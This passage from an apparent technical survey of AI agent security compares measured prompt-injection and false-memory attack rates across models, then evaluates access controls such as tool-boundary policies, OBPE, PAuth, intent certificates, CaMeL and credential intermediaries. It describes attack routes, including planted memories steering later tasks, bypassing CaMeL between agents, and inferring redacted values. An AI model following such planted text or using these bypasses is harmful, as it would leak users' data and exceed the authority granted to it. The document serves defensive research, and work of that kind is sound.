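Laboratory tests may exaggerate how well an attacker can read the timing. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the signal on a live server as the gap between average cached and uncached times, divided by their spread. It fell from 0.78 under ordinary traffic to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests. The signal did not disappear, and Abu Bakar does not recommend relying on competing requests as a defence.

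### Influence without authority

An agent reads documents to inform its actions, so an operator can't solve the problem by telling the model to disregard outside text. Zhou and Zhang distinguish choices within an existing grant from changes to the grant. In the earlier example, looking up an approved recipient's address in the directory settles a choice the user left open. Adding a new recipient proposed in a document would change the grant, so only somebody with authority over the grant can approve it.

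The form of a text doesn't show whether it has authority over an agent. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft can leave the organisation. That one word carries hardly any information, but it could release confidential data. A user can also decide in advance that the agent should follow instructions in a manager's task list, within set limits. Authority depends on the text's source and on what the user granted, and a model can't reliably work out either from the text alone.

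Role labels don't solve this, because models respect them only imperfectly. The memory experiments suggest that models give too much weight to relevance. Once a false memory was in the context, the six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested acted on it in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, but in only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. For example, a false preference about where to send exported files is relevant to a request to export a file, so the model can obey it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

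Saving outside text to memory makes the confusion worse, because weeks later the agent can treat a claim from a stranger's web page as a fact about the user. Labelling outside text as untrusted before the model reads it helps some models much more than others. Combined with a strict reminder, the labels cut the rate of storing false memories about general behaviour to 4.6% for GPT-5.5, but only to 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

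### How well trained resistance works

Developers also train models to refuse instructions that arrive in fetched text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most encouraging result in these studies, storing only 6.5% of the false memories aimed at agent actions. When an attack failed, Claude often refused explicitly, while other models more often ignored the text. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, because Claude stayed comparatively resistant to these attacks in harnesses modelled on other companies' products. The harness also accounts for part of the difference between models, since GPT-5.5 became much more resistant in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

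This is only indirect evidence about training, since the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without that training. The resistance was also narrow. Claude stored 64.2% of the false memories about general behaviour, and once a harmful memory was in its context, it acted on that memory in 60% of related agent tasks.

*MemoryDojo* gives a more recent figure for ordinary injection. The agent's memory was still empty in the first session, so testing five memory systems in effect repeated the same test on GPT-5.6-Luna five times. The plain injected passage succeeded in 21% to 25% of runs, close to the average for flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark. However, the two tests used different attacks and counted success differently, so comparing their results does not show which models are safer.

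Measuring only the immediate response can also miss most of the successful attacks. With Graphiti, the refined passage worked immediately in only 4% of runs but affected at least one later task in 30%.

The attackers in both memory studies didn't have the target's weights, and a thief who had them might do better. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made one Qwen3 model easier to attack for someone with its weights. Nobody has shown that training against prompt injection has the same side effect, but a developer can't assume that resistance measured without access to the weights would hold against someone who has them.

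## Access controls that hold when the attacker knows the model

An attacker who has the weights, the system prompt and the working context can test attacks on a nearly exact copy of an agent until one produces the request the attacker wants. Evaluators can judge an access control against such an attacker by assuming the model will request anything the attacker chooses, then working out what the control still prevents. Real attackers have less influence, but a guarantee that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

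Four designs that work outside the model meet this test, at least in part. Each requires the operator to trust something else instead.

| Design | What the check receives | When it allows a call | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy at the tool boundary | The agent's identity, the call and written rules | The rules permit it | The rules, the checking software, and the absence of any route around it |
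| Authorisation for one task | The same, plus the user's request | It fits the request | Also the software that interprets the request, and often the user's attention |
| Data-flow tracking | The call and the origin of each value in it | Each value comes from an acceptable source and may go to that destination | Also the labels on the data and the software that maintains them |
| Credentials held by an intermediary | A named operation, sometimes with the user's signed approval | The intermediary has authority to perform it | The intermediary |

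Any design that relies on the user's request or the policy fails if an attacker can write or edit that text rather than only read it.

### Fixed policy at the tool boundary

The Open Agent Passport, the specification that Uchibeke published, is a simple example. Before each tool call, a program goes through these steps:

1. It denies the call if the agent's passport is not active.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list the capability required.
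3. It looks up the rules for that capability, and denies the call if there are none.
4. It denies the call if nobody has verified the agent's identity to the level the rules require.
5. It denies the call if the details break a rule, for instance because a payment is too large.
6. Otherwise it allows the call, or refers it to a person if the passport requires approval. (The published software does not yet include the referral.)

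If the limit is $5,000 and an attacker persuades the model to request $6,000, the check denies the request, however well the attacker knows the model. This holds only if the agent's software runs the check before every call and the keys that sign the passports stay secret. Over 1,000 requests, the check added a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting network travel, while tools usually take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

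The public contest in which all 879 attempts failed is weaker evidence than it seems. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy in one place as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block every transfer, including legitimate ones. Elsewhere, Uchibeke writes that the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients. The contest therefore provides little evidence about how much useful work a strict policy allows.

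*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measures both protection and useful work. Its design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), puts a proxy between the agent and the company's systems. For each call, the proxy receives the action, the resource, the arguments and trusted facts such as the time. It also receives the agent's identity from the platform, so the model cannot choose its own. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy for a particular agent can only tighten those limits. The proxy then denies the call, holds it for approval or allows it.

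OBPE can also remove records and fields from replies before the model reads them, so nobody can extract that data from the model's context. The operator has to trust the platform, the proxy, the data's owner, the company's systems and the connector that translates each call into terms the policy uses. The design treats the model, its prompt and everything it reads as untrusted.

The study tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. It counted a security failure if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the model's answer, or a forbidden change went through.

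| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested job done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Job done safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Written rules made the model disclose less in its answers but hardly affected what it read or did. OBPE prevented nearly all the failures, but agents completed fewer tasks. Part of that drop was deliberate, because the policy denied or held the requests in 12 of the 71 tasks. Agents completed 90.0% of runs on tasks that the policy let through unchanged, and 71.7% on tasks where it trimmed the request or reply. The policy let only five tasks through unchanged, so the test doesn't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. A language model judged whether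 each task was completed. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system.

For 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who could rephrase requests for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 74.9% of runs with the prompt rules alone and 0.9% with OBPE. The attacker had neither the weights nor the policy, but the two remaining failures with OBPE suggest what a better-informed attacker would try. In both, the agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In a separate trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for different terms and reported how many records matched each one, which revealed part of the field's contents. OBPE guarantees that a removed value is absent from the reply, but someone may still infer it.

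Filtering replies also requires a description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers provided one. For the rest, an operator would have to write and maintain the description.

### Authorisation for one task

A fixed policy has to permit everything an agent might legitimately need, so it leaves an attacker many options. Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system that permits only the calls that the user's current request implies. Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

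1. The user signs the text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then reduces the program to the one transfer Chase should expect, which goes to the user's Citi account, equals a quarter of the balance, and depends on the balance exceeding $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that covers both the number and how Citi produced it.
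4. The agent requests a transfer. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates $300 and compares. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

This works even if an attacker fully controls the agent, but the operator has to trust the screen on which the user approves the task, the encrypted connections, what each server reports about its own data, and the translation by the server's model. That model reads no web pages or tool results, so an attacker who had its weights would still need a way to get text into the user's request.

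Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. The researchers constructed these calls directly instead of attacking a model, so the result doesn't depend on how well any model resists attack. All 100 tasks ran without interruption when the request specified every detail. With the original wording, only 71 did, and the other 29 led to a question for the user.

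"Stopped" means the same thing for the 634 calls. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so a user who approves without reading can still let an attack through. The same weakness affects details that come from a file. If the request is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the agent can look up the address, insert it into the request and ask the user to confirm the new text. If an attacker has edited the file, the attack then succeeds unless the user notices that the address is wrong.

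The translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server involved incurs its own translation cost. Each server also receives the user's request. In return, users don't have to approve each call, which matters because 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a single gateway that checks each tool call. A classifier, which may be a language model, turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources they may touch and the largest effect they may have. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each call against the certificate. The ordinary policy still applies, so a certificate can only narrow the agent's permissions.

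If the ordinary policy is correct and every call passes through the gateway, the agent cannot exceed that policy, no matter how badly the classifier errs. The gateway gives a weaker guarantee that the agent will stay within the user's request, which holds only if the certificate describes the request accurately and the gateway estimates each tool's effects correctly.

In the tests, three open-weight models identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, although none took effect. The certificates may have contributed little to that last result, because in a separate test with no language model, the ordinary policy alone also kept unsafe actions from taking effect by holding risky actions as drafts.

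None of the 108 legitimate trials finished without further review, and only 36 produced a draft for a person to approve. In 67 of the other 72, the model wrote a malformed call, which newer models might do less often. The slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. In a local test without a model, 95% of requests took under half a millisecond, so the models caused most of the delay. Recalculating the results with stricter limits removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but also cut the share of legitimate trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%. Zhu and Wang wrote the test tasks themselves, and both have ties to the company Accentrust.

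### Narrowing 50,000 pairs to one

For the office assistant described earlier, the set *A* of permitted actions contains 50,000 pairs of file and colleague. If *T*(*t*) is the set of pairs that fits the user's request *t*, a task-based check allows

*A* ∩ *T*(*t*)

The size of this set depends on the wording of the request and on how the check handles gaps. Suppose the finance team has four people.

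| The employee's request | Pairs PAuth allows without asking | Pairs an intent certificate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file "Draft budget" to Maria Chen | 1 | 1 if it records both limits, 50,000 if it records only "send a file" |
| Send "Draft budget" to someone in finance | 0 | 4 if it records the file and the team |
| Send the relevant file to whoever needs it | 0 | 0 if the gateway asks for clarification, up to 50,000 if it does not |

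In the first case, an attacker who knows everything about the model cannot use the assistant to send Maria the salary file or to send the budget to anyone else. A request for "the head of finance" can work just as well if the company directory is a participating server that returns the name with a signature.

The other requests don't contain enough information to identify one pair, and no check can supply what the employee left out. If the model would have to make a choice, PAuth treats it as a value no call can match, so it permits nothing until the employee decides. The certificate can let the model choose among four people, which avoids asking the employee a question but gives an attacker four options. If the classifier records the action but misses the limits, the set doesn't shrink. The limits were missing or too weak in 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts that Zhu and Wang counted.

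The count covers only the file and the recipient. If the employee also asks for a covering note, the assistant has to write it, and PAuth cannot predict the wording. The employee would then have to approve the message under PAuth's rules, even though the file and recipient were clear.

### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A request can depend on information that the user hasn't seen. An employee might ask the assistant to send the budget to the person named in the meeting notes. The assistant has to read the notes to comply, but nothing in them should cause it to add a second recipient or access another file.

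CaMeL separates the plan from the data. A planner turns the user's request into steps, and an interpreter runs them: read the notes, extract a name, look up the address, send the file. The notes can affect the name that the second step returns, but they cannot add steps. According to Zhou and Zhang, the interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others and checks a policy at each tool call. Fides, a related system, labels data throughout the agent's work to show how far it can be trusted and who may receive it.

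In simplified form, let *S*(*v*) be the set of sources that influenced a value *v*, and *R*(*v*) the set of people who may receive it. If software computes *v* from *x* and *y*, then

*S*(*v*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*)

*R*(*v*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

An email policy could require that every source of the recipient's address is trusted and that the recipient is in the content's *R*. Either condition would have caught an attack like EchoLeak, because the address came from an outsider's email and the internal files were not meant for anyone outside the company.

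The decision depends on the labels and the policy, so an attacker gains no permission by knowing the weights. The planner is a language model, and an attacker who has its weights could look for text that corrupts the plan. The attacker would still have to get that text into something the planner reads, so the operator has to decide carefully what counts as trusted. If the planner reads the agent's long-term memory, a false memory planted weeks earlier could influence the plan. For a similar reason, Zhu and Wang's gateway excludes memory, attachments and earlier model output when it derives a certificate.

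Separation can also fail when one agent calls another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch, 2026) describes an attack that worked even though every agent ran CaMeL. The first agent treated some text as untrusted data but passed it to a second agent, which treated its whole input as a trusted request. The paper's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, but someone who knew the design would choose an attack that exploits how agents pass text to each other. The attack described in the paper is therefore a better reason to adopt multi-CaMeL than the drop from 0.2% to zero.

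The software that maintains the labels needs scrutiny too. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some of Python's features make programs hard to verify before they run, and recommends a language designed for security. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists later systems that apply the same labeling idea in more detail, such as Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument.

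Tracking takes time and blocks some legitimate work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that current methods can slow agents substantially, which makes them hard to use where speed matters. Restrictions also accumulate, since anything computed from an untrusted document inherits its label. In the meeting notes example, a strict policy would refuse to send the budget at all. Operators therefore need exceptions, approved by someone with the right authority, that let less trusted data influence a decision or let restricted data leave. If an exception lets the assistant take a recipient from the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can choose the recipient.

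### Credentials held by an intermediary

None of these checks stops an attacker who has found an access key in the agent's context, so some designs keep the key in a separate program, the intermediary. The agent requests an operation, and if the intermediary allows it, the intermediary sends the request to the service with the key and returns the result. An attacker who reads the weights, the system prompt and the entire context then won't find the key, unless the service's replies contain it.

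*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare that puts a small proxy beside each agent. An audit had found keys scattered through configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys for use elsewhere. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

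An attacker can still use a key that the proxy hides. If the proxy forwards any payment request, it will send the attacker's payments too. *SUDP* (2026) addresses this by having the user sign a description of one operation. The intermediary verifies the signature and performs only that operation. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent a narrow right to invoke an action, and the agent cannot export that right to another program. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) covers changes to computing infrastructure. Its broker compares the request with a certificate, checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the system has not changed in the meantime, creates a short-lived credential and makes the change itself. The paper acknowledges that this fails if the agent has any direct route to the system.

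These designs have less test evidence behind them than the others. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that an agent completed an authenticated call through a commercial vault without holding a reusable credential, and that the vault released no credential to unrelated destinations. The researchers ran the test in their own account with read-only requests. The test shows that keeping credentials separate from the agent can work, but not how well the separation would withstand a determined attacker or how much delay it would add. The intermediary also becomes a more valuable target because it holds every key.

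### Training the model to apply permissions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, take the opposite approach and train the model to make the access decision. (This is a different group from the one behind ExtraHerO.) The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and labels mark the permissions that each document or tool requires. Before answering, the model writes out which resources the request needs, what the user may access, and whether the two match. If *X* is the labelled input, *T* this written reasoning and *Y* the answer, the model produces them with probability

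π(*Y*, *T* | *X*) = π(*T* | *X*) · π(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

The researchers fine-tuned three small open-weight models on examples in which the permissions matched, did not match or were absent. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. With matching permissions, they chose the right tool call 94.5% to 96.1% of the time, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Performance fell more on some other tasks, with one model scoring 57.0% instead of 67.3% on a broad knowledge test.

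The models also resisted most black-box attacks, such as persuasive rewording and automated rewriting. On questions about hazardous subjects, these attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time when the user had the wrong permissions. When the user had no permissions, the rate was still at most 0.27% for two of the models but reached 9.12% for the smallest. None of the attacks used gradients.

These results are good, but they only measure the model's behaviour, and the method provides no guarantee beyond that. In the notation used earlier, the permission decision is part of *M*(*w*, *s*, *c*). When the researchers inserted a false statement into the model's reasoning, for instance that the permissions did not match, the refusal rate for legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%. They took this as evidence that the reasoning determines the answer. An attacker with the weights could search in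 private for an input that makes the model write that the permissions match when they don't.

A thief who only wants the model's knowledge can more easily run a private copy and write a system prompt that lists every permission. If the model still refused, the thief could retrain it.

The method can discourage a deployed model from revealing facts stored in its weights. A check at the tool boundary cannot do this, because a model makes no tool call when it answers from memory. The method may be worthwhile as an extra layer for that purpose, but an operator should not let it replace an external check on what the agent can read or change.

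### What the external checks leave open

An attacker can still cause harm through actions that fit the task. If someone has altered the figures in the draft budget, the assistant will send the altered file to Maria Chen, as requested. PAuth would allow the call, and so would a data-flow policy that trusted the file. In the furniture shop example, a customer falsely claims that a lamp is broken and gets a refund that every rule permits.

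A policy can also be wrong. Software can find rules that conflict or never apply, but Millstone and colleagues note that it cannot tell whether the data's owner chose the right limits. Task-based checks add the risk that the system misreads the user's request. By default, PAuth asks the user about any call it didn't expect, so most errors in translating the request would cause an unnecessary question rather than an unauthorised payment. A certificate with missing limits is more dangerous because it could allow actions that should be blocked.

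Some actions also have effects that the check never evaluates. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Actions that are permitted separately can also exceed a limit together. If an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the job to two others that may each buy one, they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. A retry after a timeout can also result in a second purchase if the first one went through. To prevent this, agents need a shared record in which they reserve each purchase before making it.

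Ordinary tests can miss all of these gaps if the agent happens to behave well, which is why Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey proposes counting the unauthorised effects that remain possible too. If *P* is the set of effects the user approved and *E* the set that the controls actually allow, the requirement is

*E* ⊆ *P*

and the excess is the part of *E* outside *P*. When an employee approves one file for one colleague, the office assistant's excess is 49,999 pairs under its general permission, 999 with a fixed recipient, and zero under a correct task-based check.

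The proposed benchmarks would give each task an explicit grant of permissions, accept any plan that stays within it, and introduce problems during the run, such as a withdrawn approval, a timeout or a credential that allows more than the policy does. They would count blocked attempts, completed violations and wrongly refused plans separately. Counting wrongly refused plans matters because a control that blocks everything would also keep the agent from exceeding its grant.

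The excess doesn't change when the weights leak or the operator switches models, whereas an attack success rate may. But a simple count treats every pair alike, even though sending the salary file to the wrong colleague is worse than sending the lunch menu. For amounts of money or free text, evaluators would also have to choose categories to count. The count would also miss the altered budget, since the employee approved sending that file to that person. To find that kind of harm, evaluators would have to test what the agent does with misleading data.
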